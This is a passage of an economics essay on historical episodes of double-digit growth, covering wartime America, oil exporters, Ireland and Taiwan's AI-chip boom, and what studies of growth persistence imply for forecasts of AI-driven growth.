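An extra 1% of demand raised an average plant's TFP by about a third of a percent. In the following year, the gain was 60% to 100% larger at plants already using their capacity intensively at the start of the war. Those plants had the most to gain from better methods because they could not easily add shifts or workers. They moved from building planes almost by hand to assembly lines, subcontracted more work, and did more to reduce turnover and absenteeism. Those that produced a lot during the war also took out more patents in the following decade, which suggests that some of the learning lasted.

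Ilzetzki and Field could both be right. Ilzetzki compares plants making particular aircraft during the war, while Field compares all of manufacturing before and after it, including the cost of switching products twice. Pressure on capacity can therefore speed up a boom for a few years without making the economy more productive afterwards.

### Why it stopped

Growth slowed before the fighting ended. Mobilization peaked in November 1943. By then, few unemployed people were left to hire, factory workers were already working long weeks, and the government had built most of the plants it wanted. GDP growth fell to 7.9% in 1944, although the federal share of GDP was as high as in 1943.

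Demand then fell as quickly as it had risen. Defence spending dropped from $97.3 billion in 1944 to $28.0 billion in 1946, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment*. Real GDP fell by 13.5% between 1944 and 1947 and did not pass its wartime peak until 1951. Part of the fall was automatic. National accounts measure an army's output mainly by its costs, including pay, so GDP shrinks when soldiers go home.

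Unemployment was only 3.8% in 1948, although many economists had expected the Depression to return. Households saved 25.5% of their income in 1944, when there was little to buy, and 9.5% in 1946. Private investment rose from 5.0% of national product in 1945 to 14.7% in 1946. Output in 1947 was still 66% higher than in 1939, but much of that gain came from using workers and factories left idle in the 1930s.

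### How fast a state can push an economy with slack

The American record of double-digit growth looks much longer when measured from the bottom of the Depression. Real GDP grew by 10.1% a year from 1933 to 1944. Eight of those years, from 1935 to 1943, also pass Werker's test for a double-digit episode, with growth of 10.4% a year. But output had fallen by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and growth from 1929 to 1944 averaged 5.1% a year.

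The previous-peak rule excludes the fastest postwar recoveries but not the American war boom. American output had passed its 1937 peak by 1939, so it set a new record every year from 1940 to 1944. An economy can reach its old peak and still have millions of people out of work, because its workforce and know-how have grown since then. Excluding booms like this one would also require evidence on unemployment and on who is buying the extra output.

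A boom of this size is also hard to reproduce across the whole world. Harrison covers the five economies in the table above plus Austria, France and Italy. The combined GDP of these eight grew by 4.8% a year from 1938 to 1944, and by 7.0% in the best year, 1943. In 1942 American output rose by 13% in his figures, but the eight economies together grew by only 2%, because Soviet output fell by almost a quarter.

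## Booms from a single export: oil, company profits and AI chips

The fastest single year of growth in the World Bank's data came from oil. Equatorial Guinea, a small country on the west coast of Central Africa, grew by about 150% in 1997, more than Liberia did that year as it recovered from civil war. The growth came from the new export, not from a change in how the country's farmers and shopkeepers worked. In a small economy, one export can be worth more than everything else combined.

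### How an oil field enters GDP

GDP counts oil at its market value, less the cost of the goods and services used up in extracting it. Suppose a foreign company starts pumping 120,000 barrels a day in a country with a GDP of $5 billion. At $60 a barrel, the oil sells for $2.6 billion a year. If supplies and hired services cost $0.5 billion, the field adds $2.1 billion and GDP grows by 42%. The field may employ only a few thousand people, many of them foreigners.

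If the field pumps the same amount in the second year, it adds nothing to growth, although GDP stays 42% higher than before. When the field starts to run dry, GDP falls. A long resource boom therefore requires one new field after another.

The size of the jump also depends on the oil price statisticians use. Werker points out that a tripling of oil prices can raise recorded GDP as mechanically as new production can. That is true of GDP in current dollars. Real GDP should exclude the price rise, but it still values each new barrel at the base-year price. If oil sold for $30 in the base year, the field in the example would add about $0.8 billion, and growth would be 16% instead of 42%.

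Natural resource exports drove or enabled 17 of the 33 episodes of double-digit growth in Werker's census, more than any other cause he lists. Income from natural resources averaged 24% of GDP in the double-digit group, compared with 7.5% among countries that grew by 6 to 7% a year. Only four of the 17 also carried out serious reforms: Botswana, Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. On average, the double-digit group did worse than the slower group on every measure of the business environment and spent a smaller share of GDP on public education. Growth of 10% a year is therefore poor evidence that a country is well run, let alone that it has better technology.

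### Equatorial Guinea and Guyana

Equatorial Guinea's boom began with the Zafiro oil field, which the American company Mobil found in 1995 and brought into production the next year. GDP grew by about 67% in 1996 and 150% in 1997, which together made the economy 4.2 times as large. Those two years alone were enough to pass Werker's eight-year test. His list dates the episode from 1989, before the discovery, because the eight-year span ending in 1997 begins then. Further fields kept the average above 10% until 2010. Production then declined, and the economy has shrunk in most years since 2012.

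Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, has had the most extreme boom of recent years. A group of companies led by ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015 and began production in December 2019. World Bank data give roughly these growth rates:

| Year | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 43% |
| 2021 | 20% |
| 2022 | 63% |
| 2023 | 34% |
| 2024 | 44% |

In 2020 the rest of the economy shrank by about 7% because of the pandemic, so oil accounted for more than all of the growth. After that, growth followed the arrival of production vessels. It peaked in 2022 and again in 2024, after the second vessel started up in February 2022 and the third in November 2023. The year 2021, when no new vessel started, had the slowest growth of the five years. Growth also slowed sharply in 2025, when the fourth vessel did not start until August.

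Guyana's economy was about 5.4 times as large in 2024 as in 2019, an average growth rate of 40% a year. No other kind of boom has come so close to meeting the AI thresholds in full. Output doubled well within Cotra's four years, and average growth over the five years was above Davidson's 30%. Guyana could also pass a ten-year test, since growth of only about 3% a year from 2025 to 2029 would bring its average for the decade to 20%.

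Guyana produces roughly 0.02% of world output, so 40% growth there adds only about a hundredth of a percentage point to world growth.

Much of the income also goes abroad, although all of the oil counts towards Guyana's GDP. Under Guyana's 2016 contract, the companies may keep up to 75% of each year's oil revenue to recover their costs. They split the rest equally with the government, which also receives a 2% royalty, so the government's share can be as low as 14.5%.

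### Ireland in 2015

Rich countries can also record growth from income that belongs to foreigners. In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that the economy had grown by 26.3% in 2015, which Krugman called "leprechaun economics". The office later revised the figure to about 25%. The number of people at work had risen by only 2 to 3%.

The cause was mostly that a few multinational companies moved patents and other intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries, partly for tax reasons, and the profits from those assets moved with them. Suppose an Irish subsidiary owns the design of a phone, pays a factory in China $250 to assemble each one, and sells it for $650. The Irish company owns the phone throughout, so Ireland's accounts treat it as an Irish export and record $400 of output, although no one in Ireland handled the phone. If a subsidiary in another country had owned the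 design, the $400 would have counted toward that country's output instead.

Economists usually correct for foreign profits by using gross national income (GNI), which subtracts income that foreign owners earn in a country. This did not work well for Ireland, because companies deduct the depreciation of their patents before they calculate profits. Much of the income from the patents was therefore never counted as foreign profit and stayed in GNI.

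The statistics office now also publishes modified GNI (GNI*). It leaves out the depreciation of foreign-owned intellectual property and of aircraft that Irish companies own and lease to airlines abroad. It also leaves out the profits of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland but do little business there. In 2024 GNI* was less than 60% of GDP. To track growth during the year, officials rely more on modified domestic demand, which covers consumption, government spending and investment, excluding the trade in aircraft and intellectual property.

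GDP and the modified measure still diverge widely. In 2023 Irish GDP fell while modified domestic demand rose. In 2025 GDP again grew by more than 10%, partly because drug companies rushed exports to the United States before new tariffs took effect. Modified domestic demand grew less than half as fast.

Ireland's 2015 growth exceeded Cotra's 20% threshold in a rich country that was at peace and not recovering from a slump of that size. The output was real in that customers paid for the phones and drugs, but most of the growth came from moving existing production from one country's accounts to another's, so it added little or nothing to GWP.

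### Taiwan in 2026

Taiwan's current boom is a harder case, because AI did cause it. On 27 November 2026 Taiwan's statistics agency, the Directorate-General of Budget, Accounting and Statistics, raised its 2026 growth forecast to 13.28%. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026) reports that this would be the fastest growth since 1978, when the economy grew by 13.56%. Taiwan was in the middle of its long catch-up in 1978 but is now rich, and the agency expects GDP per capita to reach $46,767 in 2026 and $50,779 in 2027.

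The latest quarterly figures come from 黃 (2026), *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元*, a report for the news site Newtalk. The figure for the end of 2025 comes from 卡優新聞網's *前3季經濟成長14.22％ 近半世紀來最佳紀錄* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from October. Each rate measures growth from the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 12.95% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 15.44% |
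| Second quarter of 2026 | 13.31% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 14.39% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | 10.42% |

Taiwan last had a longer run of such growth in 1986 and 1987, when it lasted six quarters.

*Taiwan's Economic Growth Forecasts by Major Institutions*, a table that Taiwan's central bank published in December 2025, lists twelve forecasts of 2026 growth, which range from 1.9% to 4.5% and average 3.39%. Taiwan's statistics agency forecast 3.54% in November 2025. It raised this to 7.71% in February, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's GDP growth forecast raised to 7.71% for 2026* (2026), then to 9.64% in May and 11.05% in August. The total increase of about 7.5 points is a rough measure of how much AI demand surprised forecasters, although some other exports also recovered.

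Large cloud computing companies, most of them American, are building data centres for AI and need chips, servers and parts from Taiwan, home of TSMC, the world's largest contract chip manufacturer. *全年經濟成長衝11.05％ 上揚力道創39年來最強* (卡優新聞網, 2026) describes how many buyers pay in advance or sign long contracts to reserve factory capacity. The agency expects Taiwan to export $938.6 billion of goods in 2026. That equals more than four fifths of GDP, but exports contribute a smaller share of GDP than this because the goods contain many imported parts.

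Part of the increase comes from higher prices. Memory chips and substrates, the boards that chips are mounted on, are in short supply. In the third quarter, the dollar value of goods exports rose by 44.63%, while exports of goods and services rose by 21.65% after adjusting for price changes. The two figures also differ in coverage and currency, so the gap between them is not a clean estimate of inflation. Real GDP growth of 14% already excludes the price increases, if statisticians have measured the prices of fast-changing products correctly.

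#### Exports and investment

The boom began with exports and then spread to investment. In the third quarter of 2025 GDP grew by 7.64%, according to Taipei Times (2025), and net exports (exports minus imports) contributed 7.21 points of that. A year later, 黃 reports, GDP grew by 14.39%, of which investment contributed 6.41 points and net exports 4.84. Consumption by households and the government supplied most of the remaining 3.1 points.

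This split understates the importance of exports. Taiwanese chipmakers import much of their equipment, and imports of capital equipment rose by 58.72% in the third quarter. If a chipmaker buys a $100 million machine from abroad to fill export orders, investment rises by $100 million and net exports fall by $100 million, so GDP does not change until the machine starts producing. Investment also includes additions to stocks of parts and unfinished goods, which can't keep rising quickly for long.

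The boom is uneven across industries. Manufacturing output grew by 21.39% in the third quarter and wholesale and retail trade by 21.77%. Finance and insurance grew by 18.96%, helped by heavy trading on a rising stock market, and securities firms' revenue rose by 76.79%. Hotels and restaurants grew by only 1.49% and construction by 4.32%.

Taiwan's households have gained much less than its GDP growth suggests. GDP grew by 8.76% in 2025 after inflation, while the median household's disposable income rose by 3.4% before inflation. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, which estimates 2026 growth at 12.34%, says the gains have gone mainly to AI-related suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026).

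#### Why the agency expects a slowdown

The agency forecasts growth of 6.51% in 2027, about half the rate in 2026, although it expects demand for AI equipment to keep rising. This is because Taiwan's exports, like the output of an oil field, add to growth only if they increase. If cloud companies bought as much hardware in 2027 as in 2026, at the same prices, these exports would contribute nothing to growth that year, even though factories would be just as busy.

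The agency forecasts that exports of goods and services will rise by 11.67% in 2027, compared with 23.96% in 2026. It expects fixed investment to rise by 4.7% in 2027, while private fixed investment alone is growing by 14.90% this year. It also lists risks that could worsen the slowdown, including wider American controls on AI exports, tariffs, and local opposition to data centres. In August it noted that the main cloud companies had less free cash to spend.

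If both forecasts are right, Taiwan's economy will be 31% larger in 2027 than in 2024, an average growth rate of 9.5% a year. That would be close to the pace of Japan or Singapore in their best decade, but for only three years. Even at that rate, the economy would take more than seven years to double. The agency has repeatedly underestimated growth since 2025, so growth in 2027 may be higher than forecast.

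#### AI as the cause without AI as the worker

Taiwan's growth passes 10% because the rest of the world is buying AI hardware. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense would raise growth by doing work in offices, laboratories and factories wherever it was profitable. If that were happening in Taiwan, output per worker would rise quickly in the many industries that could use AI, including those that sell nothing to data centres. Slow growth in hotels, restaurants and construction doesn't rule this out, because these industries depend on physical work that today's AI mostly can't do. But Taiwan's growth is concentrated in chips, servers and share trading, which points to demand for hardware.

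A country that made any other product in sudden demand would show the same pattern. If the cloud companies had wanted the chips to mine cryptocurrency, Taiwan's national accounts would look much the same.

The two causes overlap somewhat. Cloud companies order chips because customers already pay for AI to do some work and because the companies expect it to do much more. Taiwan's exports therefore partly reflect those expectations. They would rise before any productivity gains appeared, and would rise just as fast if the expectations were wrong, then fall once buyers found out. Taiwan's own engineers may also be using AI to design chips and run factories, which would add growth that the national accounts can't separate from the effect of higher demand.

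Taiwan produces a little under 1% of world output at market exchange rates, so 13% growth there adds only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point to GWP growth.

### South Korea and other chip exporters

South Korea makes most of the world's memory chips, and its exporters gain from the same shortage. But its GDP grew by only about 1% in 2025, as falling construction offset strong chip sales, while Taiwan's grew by almost 9%.

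The difference comes mainly from the chip industry's share of each economy. Chips were about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, and cars, ships, steel and chemicals made up much of the rest. Taiwan sells both the chips and the servers that contain them, and its economy is a little more than half the size of South Korea's. The same increase in foreign orders therefore adds nearly twice as many percentage points to Taiwan's growth, and Taiwan has also won a larger share of the orders.

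*AI now a key driver of growth*, a mid-2026 note from the consultancy Capital Economics, lists South Korea and Taiwan among the few economies outside the United States and China where AI has added much to growth. A booming chip industry can thus noticeably raise a country's growth without bringing it close to 10%, though Taiwan is the exception because it is small and specialized.

### AI investment in the United States

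Countries that buy AI hardware have grown much more slowly than those that sell it. Capital Economics estimates that about a third of American growth over the year to mid-2026 came from AI. If growth was near the World Bank's figure of 2.1% for 2025, AI contributed about 0.7 percentage points. The consultancy thinks that more than half of China's growth in the second quarter of 2026 came directly or indirectly from AI, though it distrusts the official Chinese growth rate and uses its own estimate instead. It estimates that AI added only 0.1 to 0.2% to GDP in Britain and the euro area over the year.

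American companies pay for much of Taiwan's boom, yet much of their spending does not count towards American GDP. Suppose a company in Virginia spends $100 million on servers, including $80 million on hardware from Taiwan. American investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $80 million, so American GDP rises by $20 million. Taiwan records $80 million of exports, and its GDP rises by that amount less the cost of imported parts. Estimates that count all spending on data centres as American growth are therefore too high.

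The United States economy is also about thirty times as large as Taiwan's, so the same amount of spending changes its growth rate far less. If everything else contributed as much to US growth as it does now, AI would have to contribute more than 18 percentage points for growth to reach 20%. That is over 25 times its estimated contribution for 2026.

Capital Economics expects AI to affect the economy in three phases. Companies first spend on developing models, then on the data centres and equipment to run them. Finally, firms throughout the economy adopt the technology and become more productive. It placed the world in mid-2026 roughly in the second phase, with most of the productivity gains still to come. The first two phases raise GDP through spending, and growth from them fades once spending stops increasing. Growth in the third phase would come from higher total factor productivity (TFP),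 the source that growth thresholds for transformative AI are meant to detect.

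## Statistical studies of how long fast growth lasts

The records described so far come from exceptional countries, so they are a poor guide to how long fast growth normally lasts. Economists estimate the usual length by applying the same rule to every country with enough data. The best-known estimate is nine years, though it depends partly on the rule. It comes from the same study as many of the East Asian per-person growth rates above.

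### Splitting a country's history into episodes

Pritchett and Summers use a method that Pritchett had developed with three other economists. A computer program divides each country's GDP per capita series into stretches of steady growth, each at least eight years long. It chooses up to four break years between stretches, picking those that make steady growth fit the data most closely.

The method then discards small breaks. The first counts only if growth changes by at least 2 percentage points. After that, a break that reverses direction, such as a slowdown after an acceleration, needs a change of 3 points, while a second acceleration in a row needs only 1. India's growth rose from 2.1% a year before 1993 to 4.2%, and then to 6.3% from 2002, giving it two breaks and three episodes. France and the United States have no breaks, and Argentina has four.

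Pritchett and Summers preferred these judgement-based cut-offs to tests of statistical significance because the tests' power to detect a break varies widely from country to country.

### What came after fast growth

By this method, 25 countries had 28 episodes in which GDP per capita grew by more than 6% a year. Growth across countries averages about 2% a year with a standard deviation of 2 points, so 6% is two standard deviations above average. The median episode lasted nine years. Seven were still going when the data ended in 2010. The other 21 ended as follows:

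| Growth per year in the next episode | Episodes | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 3 | Ecuador, Gabon, Jordan |
| 0 to 2% | 7 | Dominican Republic, Greece, Ireland, Malaysia (after 1979), Paraguay, Portugal, Thailand |
| 2 to 3% | 3 | Botswana, Chile, Malaysia (after 1996) |
| 3 to 5% | 6 | Cyprus, Japan, Morocco, Singapore, South Korea (after 1991), Taiwan |
| Above 8% | 2 | China (after 1991), South Korea (after 1982) |

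Median growth after a fast episode was 2.1%, about the world average, and the median change was a slowdown of 4.65 percentage points. Only South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991 sped up. After their fast episodes, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore still grew by 3.4 to 4.4% a year, well above the median, so the East Asian cases are a misleading guide to what usually follows fast growth.

Lowering the threshold to 4% a year raises the number of episodes to 70 but hardly changes the result. The median length is still nine years, and median growth afterwards is 1.85%. Brazil, which is in this wider group, grew by 5.2% a year per person from 1967 to 1980 and then not at all for 22 years.

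Poor countries often grow quickly, but they also shrink often. Pritchett and Summers adapt figures showing that countries with incomes of $2,000 to $5,000 grew by 5.4% on average in years when they grew, compared with 3.9% in rich countries without oil. But the poorer countries' economies shrank in a third of all years, by almost 5% on average, compared with 16% of years and 2.3% for the rich countries. The years when economies shrank account for the whole difference in average growth between the two groups.

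### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency for extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A baseball player who has an outstanding month usually does worse in the next, because the first month was partly luck. To measure how strongly this applies to growth, Pritchett and Summers compared each country's growth in one decade with its growth in the next. Their persistence coefficient would be 1 if fast growers stayed exactly as far ahead as before, and 0 if past growth did not help predict later growth. Their estimates for neighbouring decades between 1950 and 2010 range from 0.2 to 0.4.

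With a coefficient of 0.3, a simple forecast is

next decade's growth = world average + 0.3 × (past growth − world average)

China's GDP per capita grew by 9.7% a year from 2000 to 2010. If the world average is 2% and 30% of China's lead over it carries over to the next decade, the forecast for that decade is 2 + 0.3 × 7.7 = 4.3% a year. The same formula gives 2.7% for the decade after. Growth of 4.3% a year would make a country 1.5 times as rich in ten years, compared with 2.5 times at 9.7%.

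Forecasts of how long fast growth will last are very uncertain. Growth in one decade explains only 6 to 13% of the variation in growth between countries in the next. Growth in the 1970s did not predict growth in the 2000s.

Rich countries also regress to the mean, though they can look like an exception. Before and during the First World War, Danish GDP per capita grew by 1.9% a year. Extending that rate for 94 years predicts Danish income in 2010 to within about 1%. Denmark was already growing at close to the world average, so extrapolation and regression to the mean give the same forecast.

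Pritchett and Summers also conclude that a country's climate, geography and institutions probably explain how rich it is better than how fast it grows. These features change slowly, so if they determined growth, growth would persist from one decade to the next, but it doesn't. Pritchett and Summers are more confident that fast growth will slow than that they can explain why or when.

Part of the regression to the mean may come from bad data. If a statistical office overstates growth in one decade and corrects the error in the next, the country appears to slow down even if its true growth never changed. This lowers the measured coefficient, and it matters most in poor countries with weak statistics.

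### How often fast growth begins

Periods of fast growth are short but begin often. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, counted the cases in which a country's growth in output per person rose by at least 2 percentage points, to at least 3.5% a year, and stayed there for eight years. They also required output to end above its earlier peak, which excludes simple recoveries, as Erdil and Besiroglu's rule for world output does.

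"Growth Accelerations" (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2005) found 83 accelerations between 1957 and 1992, spread across 60 of the 110 countries in the data. A country had a 2.7% chance of starting an acceleration in any given year, or about 25% over a decade. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average, which left output almost 40% higher after eight years than it would otherwise have been.

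Economists are bad at predicting growth accelerations. Most accelerations were unrelated to expected causes such as economic reform or a change of government, and most reforms did not produce an acceleration. A sudden jump to 6 or 7% growth in a poor country is therefore fairly common and often has no obvious cause, so the lack of an explanation is only weak evidence that something unusual, such as AI, is responsible.

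Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of the accelerations for about a decade after the first eight years. Growth stayed above 2% a year in 37 of them, fell to between 0 and 2% in 16, and turned negative in another 16. Reform did help to predict which accelerations would last. Those that followed external shocks, such as a rise in export prices, tended not to last.

### Whether growth slows at a particular income

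If fast growth ends because a country runs out of room to catch up with richer countries, slowdowns should cluster at certain levels of income. Eichengreen, Park and Shin looked for such a level in *When Fast Growing Economies Slow Down* (2011). They collected cases in which GDP per capita had grown by at least 3.5% a year for seven years and then grew at least 2 percentage points more slowly over the next seven. All the countries had incomes above $10,000, in 2005 prices at purchasing power parity. Fast growth typically slowed at about $17,000, a level China was due to reach by 2015 or soon after.

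The result weakened with a newer edition of the Penn World Table. Using that edition, *Growth Slowdowns Redux* (Eichengreen, Park and Shin, 2013) found two clusters of slowdowns, one at incomes per person of $10,000 to $11,000 and another at $15,000 to $16,000. Growth slowed by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Many countries, including Japan, Austria and Singapore, slowed twice.

The lower cluster lies just above the $10,000 cut-off, so it may partly be an artefact of that cut-off. It includes Austria in 1960 and Mexico in 1980 because the new edition revised their incomes from just below $10,000 to just above it. South Korea joined because the best estimate of when its growth slowed moved from 1997, when its income was about $17,800, to 1989, when it was about $10,600. Because the cluster depends so much on data revisions, it is weak evidence that growth stops at a fixed income level.

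Pritchett and Summers estimated how a country's income and its current growth each affect the chance that it is near a slowdown. At China's 2011 income, the chance was 4.5% for a country with average growth and 14.4% for a country growing as fast as China. Raising income to $20,000, where the risk was close to its highest, added only about 1.3 points. Growing at China's rate instead of the average rate therefore raised the estimated risk about eight times as much as the increase in income did.

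The catch-up budget may still correctly describe what eventually ends catch-up growth. But most countries slow down long before they reach the frontier, so few of them hit the upper limit the budget sets.

### What prolongs a run of growth

Berg, Ostry and Zettelmeyer (2008), in *What Makes Growth Sustained?*, studied why some periods of growth last longer than others. They defined a "growth spell" as a period that starts with a statistically significant rise in growth, to at least 2% a year per person, and ends when growth falls below 2%. They estimated how different conditions change the risk that a spell will end in the following year.

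Growth lasted longer in countries with more equal incomes, more democratic institutions, stable prices and exports that included more manufactured goods. A rise of one percentage point in American interest rates increased the risk that a growth spell would end in the following year by 25 to 50%. At most about 75 spells had data on the conditions being tested, so the conditions were tested a few at a time, and each estimate may partly reflect the effect of conditions left out.

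Growth spells began about equally often in each region, but those in Africa and Latin America were as little as half as long as those in Asia and the rich countries. After a spell ended, growth was between −1% and 3% a year in the rich countries and Asia, and between −3% and −6% in Africa.

The finding on democracy seems to conflict with one by Pritchett and Summers, who looked at 22 cases in which a country with above-average growth moved quickly from autocracy to democracy. All but one slowed down, on average from 4.8% a year to 1.3%. But many would have slowed anyway, because they had been growing unusually fast. With a persistence coefficient of 0.3, growth of 4.8% would fall to about 2.8% without any change of government, which accounts for 2 of the 3.5 points. The rest may come from disruption during the transition. That disruption can shorten a run of growth even if established democracies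 have longer ones.

### How much the rules shape the nine-year median

The eight-year minimum has the clearest effect on the median. Ten of the 28 fast episodes lasted exactly eight years, and another seven lasted nine. The method either misses a five-year burst or blends it with slower years. Including such bursts would bring the median below nine years.

The measured length of growth spells is sensitive to the minimum length a study sets, as Berg and colleagues show by running their test with both five and eight years. Their regional figures imply that finished spells averaged 10.6 years with the five-year minimum and 12.3 years with the eight-year one. The longer minimum also cut the number of finished spells from 48 to 19.

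Unfinished episodes, by contrast, make fast growth look shorter than it was. Seven of the 28 were still running in 2010, so they lasted longer than the list shows. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and their standard method counts each one as a survivor up to that date. Applying this method to the 28 episodes, and joining China's two consecutive episodes into one and South Korea's two into one, raises the median from 9 years to 11.

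Pritchett and Summers also excluded Equatorial Guinea as an extreme outlier, and the former Soviet republics because their data covered fewer than 25 years. Several of these countries, including Azerbaijan, had long booms. But 17 of the 28 episodes they counted lasted eight or nine years, so it would take six more long episodes to change the median.

The median length of runs that last at least eight years is therefore fairly robust, at around ten years. It is a weaker guide to the longest runs, because only China, South Korea and Taiwan kept growth in GDP per capita above 6% for more than twenty years. Three cases are too few to tell whether the chance of another run that long is one in ten or one in thirty.

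The persistence coefficient has a different problem, which is that slumps end sooner than booms. When Pritchett and Summers estimated the coefficient separately for the two, leaving out China and India, it was 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for those growing more slowly. A single figure of 0.3 therefore understates how persistent booms are. Using 0.44 raises the simple forecast for China from 4.3% to 5.4%. In the most recent years of their data, however, booms were no more persistent than slumps.

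The relationship may also change over time. *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita* (2025) uses data from the 1970s to 2019 and finds that the way countries move between income levels has not been stable since the mid-1990s, mainly because of changes among high-income countries. Coefficients from earlier decades may therefore predict the next decade less accurately than their standard errors suggest.

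### China and India since 2014

Pritchett and Summers published forecasts that can be checked against growth since then. Their main method adds a term for income to the simple formula, because poorer countries had recently been growing faster. With it, they forecast that GDP per capita would grow 5.0% a year in China and 4.2% in India from 2013 to 2023.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had forecast much faster growth for both countries, about 6.6% a year up to 2030. Pritchett and Summers found that the IMF's forecasts relied almost twice as heavily on past growth as history justified.

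*China's Slowdown* (Eichengreen 2024) gives China's average GDP growth as 7.1% a year in 2014–16, 6.6% in 2017–19 and 4.5% in 2020–22. Growth has been a little over 5% a year since then. China's GDP per capita rose by about 5.6% a year from 2013 to 2025. India's official accounts imply per capita growth of about 5% a year over the same period, including a fall of about 6% in GDP in the first year of the pandemic.

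| Growth in GDP per capita, per year | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2013–25 | about 5.6% | about 5% |
| Pritchett and Summers, 2013–23 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Pritchett and Summers, 2013–33 | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| OECD, 2011–30 | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Continuation of 2000–10 | 9.7% | 6.0% |

Pritchett and Summers's ten-year forecasts were the closest for both China and India, but were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points too low. The OECD's forecasts were too high, by 1.0 point for China and 1.7 for India. China would have to grow by about 9% a year from now on to reach the OECD's forecast average by 2030.

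The twenty-year forecasts look much worse. China would meet the 3.9% forecast only if its growth fell to about 1.4% a year between 2025 and 2033, and India would meet the 3.0% forecast only if it almost stopped growing. Neither seems likely, since in October 2026 the IMF forecast GDP growth for the year of 4.5% in China (*IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%*, The New Indian Express, 2026) and 7.0% in India (*IMF raises India's growth forecast to 7 pc*, IANS, 2026).

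Pritchett and Summers also tried a version that accounts for a country's size. It forecast growth of only 2.8 to 3.3% for China over ten years and 3.0 to 3.7% for India, because growth in their data was less persistent in large countries than in small ones. This version was the least accurate of their forecasts, perhaps because it was estimated without China and India and then extrapolated to them, though both are far larger than any country in the sample.

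They were also wrong to think a sudden drop more likely than a gradual decline, since China's growth has declined gradually over almost twenty years. Paul Hubbard, an Australian economist, objected in the East Asia Forum in 2014 that a regression run in the 1970s would have missed China's move to a market economy. He predicted that Chinese growth would not settle at 2 to 3% any time soon, and so far he has been right. He also cited an Australian government projection of 7% GDP growth for China up to 2025, which was about a percentage point too high.

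China's GDP per capita may have grown by only about 3.9% a year, the same as the twenty-year forecast, if official figures still overstate growth by 1.7 points a year, as one study estimated for 2008 to 2016. The economist Branko Milanovic defends the official figures in *How severe is China's growth slowdown (in historical perspective)?*, where he reports that they roughly match the Chinese household surveys he has worked with for years.

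#### Whether China's slowdown was normal

Milanovic compares China's growth with the average for 187 countries at each level of income, using about 11,000 observations from 1950 to 2024. Average growth is close to zero in the poorest countries, peaks at almost 2.5% at an income of about $10,000, and falls to 1.5% above $50,000. At China's present income the average is 2%, while China is growing by about 4.5%. If China's growth keeps falling at the recent rate, it will reach the average at an income of about $32,000, roughly 50% above today's. At growth rates between 4.5% and 2%, China would reach that income in about twelve years.

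Eichengreen, by contrast, concludes that a natural slowdown can't fully explain China's, because its growth fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2005–07 and 2020–22, while the average slowdown in his earlier sample was 3.5 points. He also attributes the fall to low returns on investment, heavy debt and weak consumption.

The 8.3-point figure, however, compares China's best three years with three pandemic years, while the sample average compares consecutive seven-year periods. Averaged over six-year periods, Eichengreen's figures show growth falling from 11.4% in 2005–10 to 7.8% in 2011–16, a slowdown of 3.6 points. By that measure, the first stage of China's slowdown was about as large as the typical one, but China had been growing unusually fast before it.

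India has hardly slowed. According to Milanovic, its GDP per capita grew by about 6% a year over the past three years, as fast as in 2002–10. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that growth per person in emerging and developing Asia will decline from 5.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in 2031, a smaller fall than regression to the mean would imply.

### The longest runs at each speed

The closing table combines two counts of growth in GDP per capita. One uses the episodes of Pritchett and Summers, which end in 2010. The other uses the windows of Hausmann and colleagues, which begin between 1957 and 1992 and last only eight years, so shorter bursts have a better chance of qualifying. The table leaves out Haiti, whose recorded growth of 12.7% a year from 1990 is almost certainly a data error, since a coup and a trade embargo damaged its economy in those years.

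China's run above 6% probably continued after 2010. Its GDP grew by 6.6% a year in 2017–19, or slightly more than 6% per person, so the run lasted about 42 years. Asia Times' *Taking the other side of the anti India bet* (2025) puts China's growth at 9.4% a year from 1991 to 2013, a faster rate than the Penn World Table's. That would extend its run above 8% to 22 years.

Neither count includes very small countries with oil. Equatorial Guinea averaged well over 10% per person for more than a decade, and Guyana is on course to do so for at least eight years. In Werker's census, 33 countries met the easier standard of 10% growth in total GDP for eight years.

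| Growth in GDP per capita, per year | Longest run | Countries, by episode (Pritchett and Summers) | Countries, by eight-year window (Hausmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6% | China, 1977–2010: 33 years (about 42 if extended to 2019) | 25 | 24 |
| At least 8% | China, 1991–2010: 19 years (22 in Asia Times' figures) | 7 | 12 |
| At least 10% | Botswana, from 1969: eight years | 0 | 1 |

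## Whether past limits would bind growth driven by AI

Apart from a few small oil producers, no country has kept growth in GDP per capita above 10% a year for longer than eight years. This may reflect a limit on how fast an economy can grow, or only what countries achieved while people did most of the work.

In their 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about whether East Asia's double-digit growth is a precedent for AI. Clancy objects that no sudden influx of intelligence caused that growth. This weakens Besiroglu's precedent, but it also weakens the inference that growth from AI would fade on the same schedule as the Asian booms. If the booms had other causes, they may also have ended for other reasons.

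Clancy's better evidence comes from the United States, an economy at the technological frontier. GDP per capita there kept growing by about 2% a year while electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life. Besiroglu answers that these technologies did not replace people in all kinds of work. Each still needed workers and inventors, whose numbers can grow by only a few per cent a year.

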